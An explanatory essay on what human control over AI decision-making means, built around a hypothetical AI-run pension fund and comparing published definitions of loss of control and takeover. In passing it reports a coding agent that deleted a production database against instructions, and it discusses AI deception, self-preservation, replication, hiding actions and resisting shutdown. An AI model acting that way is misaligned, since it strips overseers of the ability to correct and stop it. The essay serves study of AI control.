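# What It Means for Humans to Remain in Control When AI Systems Make All Decisions

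## The question and where it comes from

Control over an organisation is the ability to set its goals and have them reliably achieved. It doesn't require making every decision. Shareholders leave most choices to managers, and voters leave most choices to ministers and officials, though they sometimes lose control by doing so. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems may take this delegation to an extreme by making every important decision in a company or government, with no human manager or official in between. Whether people would still be in control would then depend on what powers they had kept.

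Suppose an owner leaves her whole company to a manager. She has told him what she wants from the business, she reads the accounts, and she could replace him next month. Most people would still say she is in control, even though she has not picked a supplier or set a price in years. Now suppose a ruler signs every decree, but his advisers draft the decrees, choose which matters reach him, and supply everything he knows about them. He has never sent a decree back. Legally he makes every decision in the country, but it is doubtful that he controls any of them.

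Real owners and rulers mostly fall somewhere in between. Marks (1999) writes in *The Separation of Ownership and Control* that shareholders in publicly held companies have little or no direct control over management decisions, chiefly because many scattered owners find it hard to act together. Legal authority over someone does not guarantee their obedience. Wiener (1960) supposed in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that the clever Greek slave of a duller Roman must often have dominated his master's actions. If AI systems made all the decisions, people might end up like the owner or like the ruler, and we could not tell which by counting the decisions each side makes.

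### Four activities inside a decision

"Making the decisions" covers at least four activities. At a pension fund, for example, somebody chooses the goal, such as paying every pension in full. Somebody chooses the means, such as which bonds to buy and which shares to sell. Somebody carries out the choice by placing the orders. Somebody reviews the results and then rewards, corrects or replaces whoever produced them.

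In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) similarly divided a company's decisions into initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation, and monitoring (measuring performance and applying rewards). They called initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control", which is narrower than control over an organisation as a whole. They hypothesised that organisations whose decision-makers do not bear the financial consequences survive by giving decision management and decision control to different people. The owner in the example has given up decision management and kept monitoring. The ruler ratifies everything, but his case shows that ratification may give little control when the same people write the proposals and report on the results.

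Fama and Jensen's list has no step for choosing goals. They studied private organisations, whose contracts direct decisions towards the interests of the people who carry the leftover risk, so they could treat the goal as settled. Nobody can do that for a government, and even in a business, goals and means are hard to separate. The goal "pay every pension in full" doesn't specify how much risk to run, whether to hold shares in arms makers, or whether today's pensioners or today's young workers bear a shortfall. Whoever chooses the means will settle some of these questions, so an AI system given only that job may end up choosing part of the goal.

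### Principals, agents and alignment

The standard terms for acting through others come from economics. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) define an agency relationship as a contract in which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. Delegation here means that the principal lets the agent decide but keeps the right to take the decision back.

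An agent with interests of its own will not always do what is best for the principal. According to Jensen and Meckling, the principal can offer incentives and pay for monitoring, in which they include budget limits and operating rules. The agent can also spend resources on guarantees of good behaviour, which they call bonding. Some gap usually remains between what the agent does and what would serve the principal best, and the cost of that gap is the "residual loss". Agency costs are the sum of monitoring, bonding and residual loss. Since these costs are almost never zero, even human managers are not perfectly controlled, so perfect control is too strict a test for AI systems.

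With AI systems, the trouble has another source. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), which argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, collects more than thirty definitions of the control problem and related problems. One defines it as a principal-agent problem in which the human cannot describe their preferences well enough to program them into the machine. A human manager may understand the owner perfectly and still pursue something else, but a machine can also go wrong by following its instructions exactly, if those instructions poorly described what anyone wanted.

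An AI system is aligned when its aims match those its principals intend. Yampolskiy quotes a formal version: an AI system A is aligned with a human H over a set of options if, for any two options x and y, whenever H values y at least as highly as x, A does too. Read literally, this condition also admits a system that is indifferent between all options, so it can only be a minimum requirement. The definition doesn't cover whether H can stop or redirect A. A system that ranks every option as its principal does could therefore be impossible to switch off, and being able to switch a system off doesn't make it aligned. Another entry in the collection is closer to control, holding that people should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems, in pursuit of objectives people have chosen.

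### Machines too fast to correct

The worry about losing control to machines is older than the computer. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, traced it to the Victorian writer Samuel Butler. In 1960, Wiener explained how this loss of control could happen. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand anything their machines do. But a machine can finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and by then it is too late for criticism to matter.

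Wiener compared the operator of such a machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he receives no signal of where his limbs are. The operator's power to intervene is no help if he does not know when to use it. Wiener's business example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner might go bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to correct had better be sure that the purpose put into it is the one they really want. In terms of the four activities, speed prevents timely review, so the outcome depends almost entirely on having chosen the goal well.

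Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had taught a computer to beat him at checkers, disagreed in the journal Science that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the passage in which he argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer laid down. He may have been right about where the intentions come from, but the owner of the bottle factory also gave it its purpose and still went bankrupt.

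By 1964 the concern had shifted from speed to the temptation to let machines decide. Wiener told an interviewer in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* that the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness", an unwillingness to make decisions that leads people to leave even the use of the machines to the machines. Burck (1964) responded to the same fear in the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?*, arguing that a company that left its judgement to a computer would be easy prey for smarter competitors. That argument holds only while the computer's judgement is worse than people's. Burck conceded elsewhere in the article that if computers ever surpassed human brainpower, their judgements would be superior too. Companies that kept human decision-makers would then be at a competitive disadvantage.

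### The argument from drift

The best-known statement of how people might lose control without a struggle comes from the manifesto that Theodore Kaczynski got into print in 1995. Kaczynski was a mathematician whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted the passage in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, naming its author only on the next page. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, read it there and reprinted it in Wired, in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but admitted that he "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

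Kaczynski's argument supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can, and that people let those machines make decisions without human oversight. He sets aside the possibilities that machines seize power or that people voluntarily surrender it.

1. As society grows more complex and machines more intelligent, decisions made by machines bring better results than decisions made by people.
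2. People therefore leave more and more decisions to machines.
3. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make intelligently.
4. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide.
5. So people have no practical choice but to accept all the machines' decisions, and the machines are in effective control.

The story is persuasive mainly because it does not require anyone to be foolish or wicked. Its weak point is the step to the conclusion, because people can depend on experts and still control them. A city cannot do without its water engineers, and most residents could not do the engineers' work, yet the city can set the standard for clean water and dismiss an engineer who misses it. The conclusion follows only if people can neither redirect the machines while they keep running nor replace one system with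 another. The third premise gives some reason to fear this, since someone who cannot make a decision intelligently may also be unable to tell a good decision-maker from a bad one. But it does not prove it, because judging results is sometimes far easier than producing them.

Kaczynski also considered the case where humans keep control, and expected a tiny elite to hold it while everyone else became superfluous. Whether or not he was right, "people are in control" could be true of only a few hundred people.

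The drift argument has since been made by more respectable sources. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), says that each decision to delegate to AI might make sense, yet millions of them could leave no human really deciding anything. One mechanism he describes is an AI system that casts no vote but shapes which options people see, much as the ruler's advisers do. Other writers use "gradual disempowerment" to describe a wider decline in human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. In 2026, some people proposed deliberately handing government to AI systems, a possibility Kaczynski had set aside.

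### How much AI systems decide in late 2026

On December 1, 2026, Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, wrote that key decisions across global society could soon pass from people to machines. The available measurements show a narrower shift, concentrated in software. AI companies use the word "agent" for a system that can act through tools, such as by running code or sending messages. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes engineers moving from prompting such systems to operating fleets of them, in which some agents approve the actions of others. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses customers' use of the company's models up to early 2026, found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agents' actions, while finance and every other business field each accounted for a few percentage points at most.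 About 73% of actions appeared to have a human involved in some way. New users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, though they also interrupted it more often. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace step-by-step human approval by default for most individual and team subscribers. Users had been approving 97% of individual permission requests, but they rejected 39% of the plans the system proposed. The announcement also describes research agents at the company Nuro that work overnight to raise scores on chosen measures and return finished code for people to review in the morning. The usage figures and the Nuro example all come from Anthropic, which sells the product. Still, they suggest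 that many users have stopped supervising how the work gets done, but still dispute the means when they see a plan and still choose the goals.

### A pension fund run by an AI system

Delegating software work to AI is relatively low-risk, because an engineer can often run the program and see whether it works. Most important decisions in companies and governments can't be tested so quickly, so a better test case is a hypothetical public pension fund with a million members. An AI system makes all the fund's investments, decides whom it hires and dismisses, and votes its shares in other companies. Human trustees keep the legal right to instruct and dismiss the system.

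The investment part has a modest precedent. Burck reported in 1964 that Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT had written a program that predicted which shares an investment trust officer would choose for each portfolio, and how many of each. The invented fund differs in that no human makes the investment decisions.

The trustees act as agents for the members, and the AI system acts as an agent for the trustees. The first relationship is ordinary. Fama and Jensen observed that most people with a stake in a financial mutual, a firm that belongs to its customers, are not qualified to take part in its decisions and so leave even ratification and monitoring to others. In the second relationship, which is new, the trustees choose the goal, and the system chooses the means and carries them out. Review is awkward because the trustees have the right to review the system's work, but most of the figures they would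 use come from the system.

On paper, the trustees are like the owner with her manager, because they can say what they want and end the arrangement. But if they could not follow the reasons for a trade, or if no human staff remained who could run the fund for a week without the system, they might have become the ruler who signs, even though their legal rights would be the same.

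## How writers define takeover and loss of control

Writers use "loss of control" to mean either that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, or that they can no longer steer the outcomes they care about. The pension fund's trustees could point to their legal powers and say they are still in control, while a critic could reply that they lost control on the day they stopped making decisions, and each could find a published definition in support. Either kind of loss can happen without the other. A hospital might be unable to switch off a scheduling system that still produces good rosters, and a town might keep full command of its own AI systems while systems elsewhere put its employers out of business.

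Takeover means that AI systems use force, deception or other means to gain power over people who did not choose to give it to them. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most discussion of loss of control is about takeover by capable, misaligned systems. They add that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. If a faulty system destroyed a pension fund's membership records, for example, the trustees could no longer pay the right pensions, even though no AI system had gained power over them.

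### Three test cases

Definitions that sound alike can give different answers about the same event. Three cases bring this out.

- The stopped agent. An AI agent acts against its instructions, and people stop it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mention a coding system that wiped a whole production database after its users had told it to change nothing. The mid-2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was of the same general type.
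- The dismissible system. The pension fund's AI system makes every decision and does whatever the trustees tell it. They can replace it at a cost the fund can bear.
- The indispensable system. Ten years later, the same system still obeys. But the human staff have gone, no rival can take over the accounts, and dismissing the system would stop pension payments for a year. The trustees' legal rights have not changed.

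Some definitions concern whole societies. For those, suppose that most companies and ministries have made the same arrangement as the fund.

### Definitions about the AI system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, defines loss of control scenarios as those in which at least one general-purpose AI system runs outside "anyone's control" and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The stopped agent doesn't qualify, because people regained control easily. Nor does the dismissible system, because the trustees never lost the ability to adjust or halt it, which is roughly what the glossary means by control. The indispensable system is harder to classify. Halting it would be "extremely costly", but it still follows instructions, so calling it outside anyone's control is odd. The trustees have about half of the control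 the glossary describes, because they can adjust the system's behaviour but can't halt it without serious consequences.

The cost condition is new. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and the 2026 glossary still has that wording. Stix and colleagues had pointed out that this left it unclear whether a case where recovery was possible but very difficult and expensive would count as loss of control. The new definition includes such cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its response plan on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", and adopts the definition because, it says, the definition singles out catastrophic and existential risks. But the definition doesn't mention harm, so it isn't limited to those risks. Something can be practically impossible to recall and still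 do bearable damage. The 2025 edition gives the example of computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

The 2025 edition also divided loss of control into active and passive forms. In active loss, AI systems undermine human control, perhaps by hiding what they are doing or by making themselves hard to shut down. In passive loss, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they trust the systems so much that they stop checking their decisions. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like.

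Passive loss therefore depends on whether anyone is exercising oversight, not on how hard it would be to stop using the system. Trustees who could dismiss the system tomorrow, but who never look at what it does, may already have lost control passively. The idea draws partly on research into automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output without enough scrutiny. In one experiment that the 2026 edition describes, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. The task was small, so the result is only limited evidence about how people would oversee a system running a pension fund. The 2025 edition acknowledged that researchers had studied passive loss very little.

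The section on loss of control in the 2026 edition covers only the active form. A footnote excludes passive loss and refers readers to a section on human autonomy that partly discusses similar scenarios. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) narrow the subject further in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They define loss of control from the developer's point of view, as no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system, and concentrate on systems that seek power. They reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025, looking for properties such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. Because they excluded passive and delegated routes, their conclusion has little bearing on the fund, where the trustees' dependence on AI is a greater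 concern than deception by it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks, and its definition is much easier to satisfy. It describes the danger of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The full text, which Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) quote in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, also lists possible sources such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes of goal. The code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumes that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations it covers.

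The EU wording does not require the loss to be lasting. Stix and colleagues say it arguably applies to events that have already happened, including the wiped database, because the user could not *reliably* direct the system. They conclude that the International AI Safety Report's definition would exclude the database incident. Other fields also use "loss of control" for brief, recoverable events. In aviation, it can mean that an aircraft has deviated from its intended flightpath.

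How the EU definition applies to the indispensable system depends on what "ability" means. The trustees could switch the system off now, because the switch works, but then they could not pay a million pensions. They still have the ability if a working switch is enough, but they have lost it if they must also be able to use the switch without unacceptable consequences.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, attaches legal duties to loss of control without defining control. The text in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, uses the idea in two definitions (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "catastrophic risk" includes the risk that a frontier model, one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, contributes to a single incident by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The incident must kill or seriously injure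 more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. A "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state within 15 days, includes loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.

SB 53's control provisions would therefore cover the stopped agent only if it did serious harm. They would not cover the fund's system while it obeyed, even if it lost well over $1 billion on an investment. That scope is reasonable for a law about dangerous models, but it leaves out most of what worries people about delegating decisions to AI.

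These definitions also differ over *whose* control matters. Suppose the fund's system ignored the trustees and obeyed the company that built it. The International AI Safety Report's definition would not count this as loss of control, because it requires the system to be outside "anyone's" control, and the company would still control it. Under SB 53, evading the user is enough if the harm is large. The trustees and members would have lost control in any ordinary sense.

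### Definitions about what happens to people

Chin and colleagues summarise the philosopher Adam Bales's 2024 account of AI takeover as describing three forms of disempowerment. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future.

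The three can occur separately. If AI-run investors bought up most of the housing in a country, the fund's members might find that their pensions no longer covered the rent. They would be incapacitated, even though no machine had given them an order. Or the members might live comfortably and obey nobody while AI systems set the direction of the economy. They would then be disenfranchised without any obvious hardship.

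Disenfranchisement is the form most relevant to the dismissible system. If every major institution ran as the fund does, AI systems would make nearly all the choices that shape the future. People would still set the goals, but it is debatable whether they or the AI systems would have the key role. A vague goal such as "pay every pension in full" leaves so much undecided that there is a good case that the AI systems would have it.

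Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who works on AI risk, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. As Barrett and colleagues summarize it, a decisive loss of control is a quick and overt takeover, while in an accumulative loss, threats and vulnerabilities caused by AI build up until some trigger causes humans to lose control. This distinction concerns pace and pattern, so it is separate from the one between active and passive loss. For example, a system that used deceit to gain access to one account after another would undermine control actively but gradually.

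After ten years, the fund fits the early part of an accumulative account. It is seriously vulnerable because nobody could take over if the system failed. But nothing has gone wrong yet, and on Kasirzadeh's account the loss occurs when an event triggers it, such as a market crash or a corrupted software update.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre uses the term "control inversion", which Barrett and colleagues explain as the AI coming to control its human controllers. This is a stronger condition than people losing control, because a runaway system might control nobody. The dismissible system clearly fails to meet it. The indispensable system might meet it without ever disobeying. If it requested a larger computing budget each year, the trustees might always agree because refusing could interrupt the pensions. Their instructions would then increasingly follow from the system's needs, and it would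 be hard to tell whether the trustees were still directing the system.

### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues tried to organize the definitions by placing scenarios on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Interrupting it includes both stopping the AI system from doing more damage and stopping the damage already under way. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, without having to stand the fallen ones back up.

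They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss of control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They used that cost as a stand-in for both axes and converted it to a logarithmic score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100, and each tenfold increase adds about 7 points. From the graph, they derived three degrees of loss of control. *Deviation* covers events that are fairly easy to contain and cost less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from a US government risk assessment. *Bounded* loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as with human extinction, the outcome in 4 of the 12 scenarios. A government using these degrees can take the wiped database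 seriously without treating it as a small version of extinction.

The method is less useful for studying delegation because its graph cannot show an event that is mild but permanent. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, so every scenario has the same score on both axes. They accept that the two are not always equivalent but think they nearly are for these 12 scenarios. The indispensable system, which is outside their sample, is a counterexample. It pays every pension on time, so its severity is close to zero, but the trustees cannot get out of the arrangement, and none of the three degrees fits. Stix and colleagues also excluded human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature and considered only scenarios with bad outcomes.

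Not everyone agrees that the severity is close to zero. Barrett and colleagues report Francesca Gomez's view that losing control over an AI system is itself a psychological harm, which people should prevent regardless of any other consequences. On that view, the trustees and members have already been harmed, even if every payment arrives.

### The three cases compared

The table applies each definition to the three cases. The verdicts on the stopped agent under the International AI Safety Report's and the EU code's definitions come from a published discussion by Stix and colleagues. The other verdicts are interpretations of the definitions' wording, and several are debatable.

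| Definition | Stopped agent | Dismissible system | Indispensable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | No | Unclear: too costly to halt, but still obedient |
| Passive loss, in the *International AI Safety Report* | No | Only if meaningful oversight has stopped | Likely, if dependence has weakened oversight |
| EU code of practice | Arguably yes | No | Only if an unaffordable shutdown is no real ability |
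| SB 53 | Only if the harm is serious enough | No | No |
| Bales: domination | No | Doubtful: its power comes from the trustees | Arguable |
| Bales: incapacitation | No | No | Arguable: people cannot get pensions without it |
| Bales: disenfranchisement | No | Arguably yes, across a whole society | Yes, across a whole society |
| Kasirzadeh: decisive | No | No | No |
| Kasirzadeh: accumulative | No, though many such events could add up | No | Not yet, but the vulnerability is there |
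| Aguirre: control inversion | No | No | Possible, if its needs dictate the instructions |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation, if the cost is limited | Outside the scheme | Outside the scheme |

The definitions that most readily include the stopped agent apply least to delegation. Disenfranchisement, which fits delegation best, does not involve disobedience. A government using the EU wording and a philosopher using Bales's could therefore both worry about "loss of control" but hardly ever about the same event.

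### Why writers disagree about the dismissible system

People disagree about the dismissible system partly because they use the word "control" differently. Two people can agree that the system picks every investment, that the trustees wrote its goal, and that the trustees could replace it next month. One may still say the trustees have lost control, meaning that they no longer decide anything, while the other says they have kept it, meaning that they can still redirect the system. They could resolve that part of the disagreement by saying "decide" and "redirect" instead of "control".

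According to Uuk and colleagues, Yampolskiy argues that fully delegating decisions to AI would lead to loss of control because the system would no longer follow human commands or intentions and would pursue goals autonomously. The fund's system does follow commands, so by this description the trustees have not fully delegated decisions to it in Yampolskiy's sense. Someone could therefore accept his argument and still believe that the trustees are in control.

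Even when the words are clear, writers draw the line in different places. One possible line is consent, which separates takeover from delegation and from handover, where people deliberately give AI systems lasting authority. Under that test, no takeover has occurred when the trustees choose the dismissible system. Ten years later, consent is less clear, because the trustees agreed to use the system but may never have agreed to become unable to replace it. The fund's younger members had no say in either. The *International AI Safety Report* doesn't treat consent as a safeguard. Its active scenarios include one in which a single person deliberately cedes control by telling a capable system to resist interference and ignore later requests, which leaves everybody else without control too.

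Under the reversibility test, which underlies the "extremely costly or impossible" wording, people lose control when they can no longer dismiss the system. The test is appealing because people who can reverse an arrangement can correct their mistakes. But the cost of reversal rises gradually, and how much is too much depends on who has to cover it. A national government might be able to rescue a fund that could not rescue itself. The test also counts trustees as in control if they could dismiss the system but never check whether they should.

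If the test is human participation, the line comes earlier, and the dismissible system may already have crossed it. Bales's concept of disenfranchisement and accounts of gradual disempowerment are close to this idea. But most of the fund's members took no part in its decisions even when human managers made them. Someone who thinks participation is essential has to explain why the members lose something when the last human manager leaves. They might answer that the managers used to be people like the members, and that the members could have argued with them.

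To see how much of the dispute is real, suppose engineers could guarantee that the system would always be easy to replace and that the trustees would always be competent to replace it. That should satisfy someone who cares only about reversibility, but someone who cares about participation would still object. Without the guarantee, both may oppose the same policy for different reasons, because competition and convenience could make a replaceable system indispensable. The likelihood of that is an empirical question, whichever definition one chooses.

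### The objection that people never had control

A more radical objection is that people never had control and so cannot lose it. Chin and colleagues attribute this argument to Lee (2021). It has some force when applied to humanity as a whole. No person or government chose the course of the industrial revolution, and countries have fought wars that few of their leaders wanted. If control means setting goals and reliably achieving them, humanity has seldom had control, because it has seldom agreed on a goal, let alone achieved one. Stix and colleagues describe an existential catastrophe as humanity losing control over its future "in an absolute sense", and a sceptic can fairly ask when humanity had that control.

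Chin and colleagues propose a framework that can be used to reply to the sceptic. In it, control exists at different levels and is always relative to someone. Nobody may have controlled civilisation, but trustees have managed pension funds, voters have removed governments, and cities have decided how clean their water should be. These people had control and could lose it. Chin and colleagues partly agree with the sceptic, since they think the potential for such losses has existed for a long time and doesn't require superintelligent machines.

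The reply works less well for claims about humanity's future as a whole. Human choices produced the course of history, and most of those choices served somebody's purposes. If AI systems made the choices instead, the course could drift away from anything people want. That would be a serious change, but "loss of influence" describes it more accurately than "loss of control", because no individual was ever able to set the overall course.

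## What being in control consists of

Trustees, voters and cities can lose control only if they had it, but most definitions of losing control don't say what having it means. Writers have described control in three main ways: as the ability to reach goals one has set, as a relation between a machine's behaviour and the people who must answer for it, and as having outcomes follow one's preferences. These descriptions differ in how much a person has to do to be in control. The pension fund's trustees still choose its goal, but most of its million members choose nothing, so an account that counts the trustees as being in control may not count the members.

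### Setting goals and reaching them

Control can be understood as setting goals and reliably achieving them. Chin and colleagues add that the goals must be "plausibly attainable" and not a foregone conclusion. Their wording excludes luck. A lottery winner did not control the draw, because nobody can win the lottery reliably without cheating. It also excludes outcomes that would have happened anyway, so humanity does not control the sunrise, even though people want the sun to rise every morning and it does. What counts as plausible or reliable depends on the context, and Chin and colleagues leave that judgement to whoever sets the goal.

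People can meet this definition without choosing how others do the work, like the owner who leaves her company to a manager. In Chin and colleagues' example, a delivery company sets the routes and schedule, and each driver decides how to drive the truck and unload the parcels. The company still gets its parcels delivered on time, partly by shaping the drivers' situation, for instance by offering a bonus for reaching a target.

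Anyone in control has to meet four requirements, according to Chin and colleagues, and the fund's trustees could fail any of them.

The trustees must be able to set goals and change them. Goals range from broad ideals through strategic and tactical goals to day-to-day operational ones. For the fund, the ideal might be a secure old age for every member, and the strategic goal to pay every pension in full. A tactical goal might be to hold enough bonds to cover ten years of payments, and an operational one to buy a particular bond on Tuesday. The trustees can leave the lower levels to the AI system and still meet the requirement. They would fail to meet it if they could no longer agree on a strategic goal, or if nobody could change that goal once the system was running.

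They also need a working control loop, in which somebody or something senses the state of the world, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses again. A thermostat does this to control a room's temperature. The fund's AI system runs a loop for the investments by reading prices, choosing trades and placing orders. The trustees need a separate loop around the AI system, in which they read the results, judge them, and change the instructions if necessary. Choosing to do nothing counts as a decision, so a board that has issued no instructions in years is still running a loop if it studies the results every quarter and chooses to leave the system alone, but not if it never opens the report.

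The loop must have enough capacity to cope with disturbances, an idea that Chin and colleagues take from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks this capacity, and so does a thermostat that checks the temperature once a year. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, since a powerful heater is little use in a blizzard if somebody has set it never to run at full power. Similarly, the trustees' right to dismiss the AI system adds little to what they can achieve if they all know they would never dare to use it.

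Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole well enough. A driver may dislike some of the company's plans and have unrelated goals, such as learning the guitar, as long as the parcels arrive. A closer fit usually makes an agent less adaptable, because the rules that keep it in line also limit how it can respond to unexpected events. A mandate to hold only ordinary government bonds would make the fund's AI system easy to keep in line, but would leave it with almost no way to protect the fund against high inflation.

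People can meet these requirements for one goal and not for another. Chin and colleagues write f(g, s) = yes when s is a reliable means of reaching goal g. Someone is in control of g if they have at least one such s available. At the fund, the trustees may control whether pensions arrive on time but not which shares the fund holds. The members may control neither if they can't influence the board. The company that built the AI system may control things that neither group knows about. Whether people are in control of the fund therefore depends on which people and which goal are meant.

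On this account, someone can be in control without deciding anything about the means, but they must still set a goal, which is a kind of decision.

One weakness is that people can gain control by wanting less. Chin and colleagues hold that people are in control in general, not just with respect to a particular goal, if they set only goals they have a reliable means of reaching. Suppose the AI system offers eight slightly different portfolios of government bonds and buys nothing else. Trustees who have learned to ask only for bonds will reach every goal they set. The condition about foregone conclusions doesn't exclude this case, because the trustees do choose among the eight. How much control they have seems to depend on the goals they could have reached, as well as on their success with the goals they have.

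### Answering for what a machine does

"Meaningful human control" began as a demand about weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on autonomy in British weapons, and note that it still has no universally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, based a philosophical account of it on a theory of when people are morally responsible for their actions. They argue that having a human present is not enough, because someone who only presses a button whenever a light comes on has little influence over what happens. They propose two necessary conditions, called tracking and tracing.

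To meet the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would have changed to match if those reasons or facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error, but only by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The fund's AI system could have the same fault. Suppose the trustees want no shares in companies that use forced labour, and the system has never bought any, but only because those companies' share prices were too volatile. The system isn't tracking the trustees' reasons, and it may buy the shares as soon as the prices settle.

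The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it might have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Everyone may mean well, but no single person meets both requirements, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control and there is a gap in responsibility.

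Neither condition requires a human decision about each case. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a person must approve every attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree in principle, because people can control an outcome from a distance in time and space. Even a trustee who joined the board last month and has not yet decided anything could satisfy the tracing condition, as long as she understands the AI system and accepts that members may blame her for what it does. Liu and Xu, by contrast, want AI to serve only as a support tool in high-risk work such as controlling surgical robots or weapons, with a human making the final decision. If investing a million people's pensions is high-risk work, the fund would fail their test from the start.

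A member of the fund learns little about whether her own wishes count from knowing that its AI system is under meaningful human control. The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons the system must respond to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a self-driving car should follow society's traffic rules, but possibly not an individual driver's peculiar reading of them. By the same reasoning, the fund's AI system could be under meaningful human control while ignoring the trustees, if the relevant reasons were those of lawmakers or designers. The reasons needn't be good ones, either. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack still controls it. These results fit the concept's purpose, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes as avoiding situations in which no moral agent is responsible. One responsible person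 may be enough for that, even if nobody else has any influence.

### Having one's way without choosing

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished choosing directly from having the effective power to get what one would choose, though the two usually go together. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, explains the difference with Sen's example of an unconscious patient. The patient prefers to avoid a certain treatment, and the doctors withhold it, although they think this lowers the chances of recovery. The patient gets what they would have chosen without making the choice. Sen thought this served the patient's liberty well, and concluded that it is inadequate to look only at "who is exercising control". By "control" Sen meant direct choice, so the patient has liberty without control in that sense. If control means having one's goals reliably achieved, the patient still has some control.

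So a person can decide nothing and still have power over an outcome. A pension member who has never read the fund's mandate could have such power if the fund invests in a certain way because she would want it to. Pettit argues that the outcome has to depend on the preference, whatever the preference is, and not just happen to match it. Otherwise a prisoner could become free simply by coming to like prison. The trustees who learned to want only bonds get what they want, but they lack effective power over the choice between bonds and shares because they would not get shares if they wanted them.

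Other people can act on someone's preference in several ways. They might follow what the person says now, or instructions the person left earlier. They might have to guess, knowing that they will lose the job if they guess badly. Or they might carry on under an arrangement that the person would change if it stopped suiting them. Pettit calls the preference's control in this last case "virtual". A board that never intervenes because the AI system gives it no cause to can have this kind of control, but only if it would notice when the results stopped suiting it.

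An unconscious patient can't change their mind, and if a new treatment appears, the doctors have to guess whether the patient would want it. An AI system that knew the patient well might guess better than the doctors, but the patient would still have no way to correct it. Chin and colleagues would probably say that the patient has lost control, because they think control requires being able to reset one's goals.

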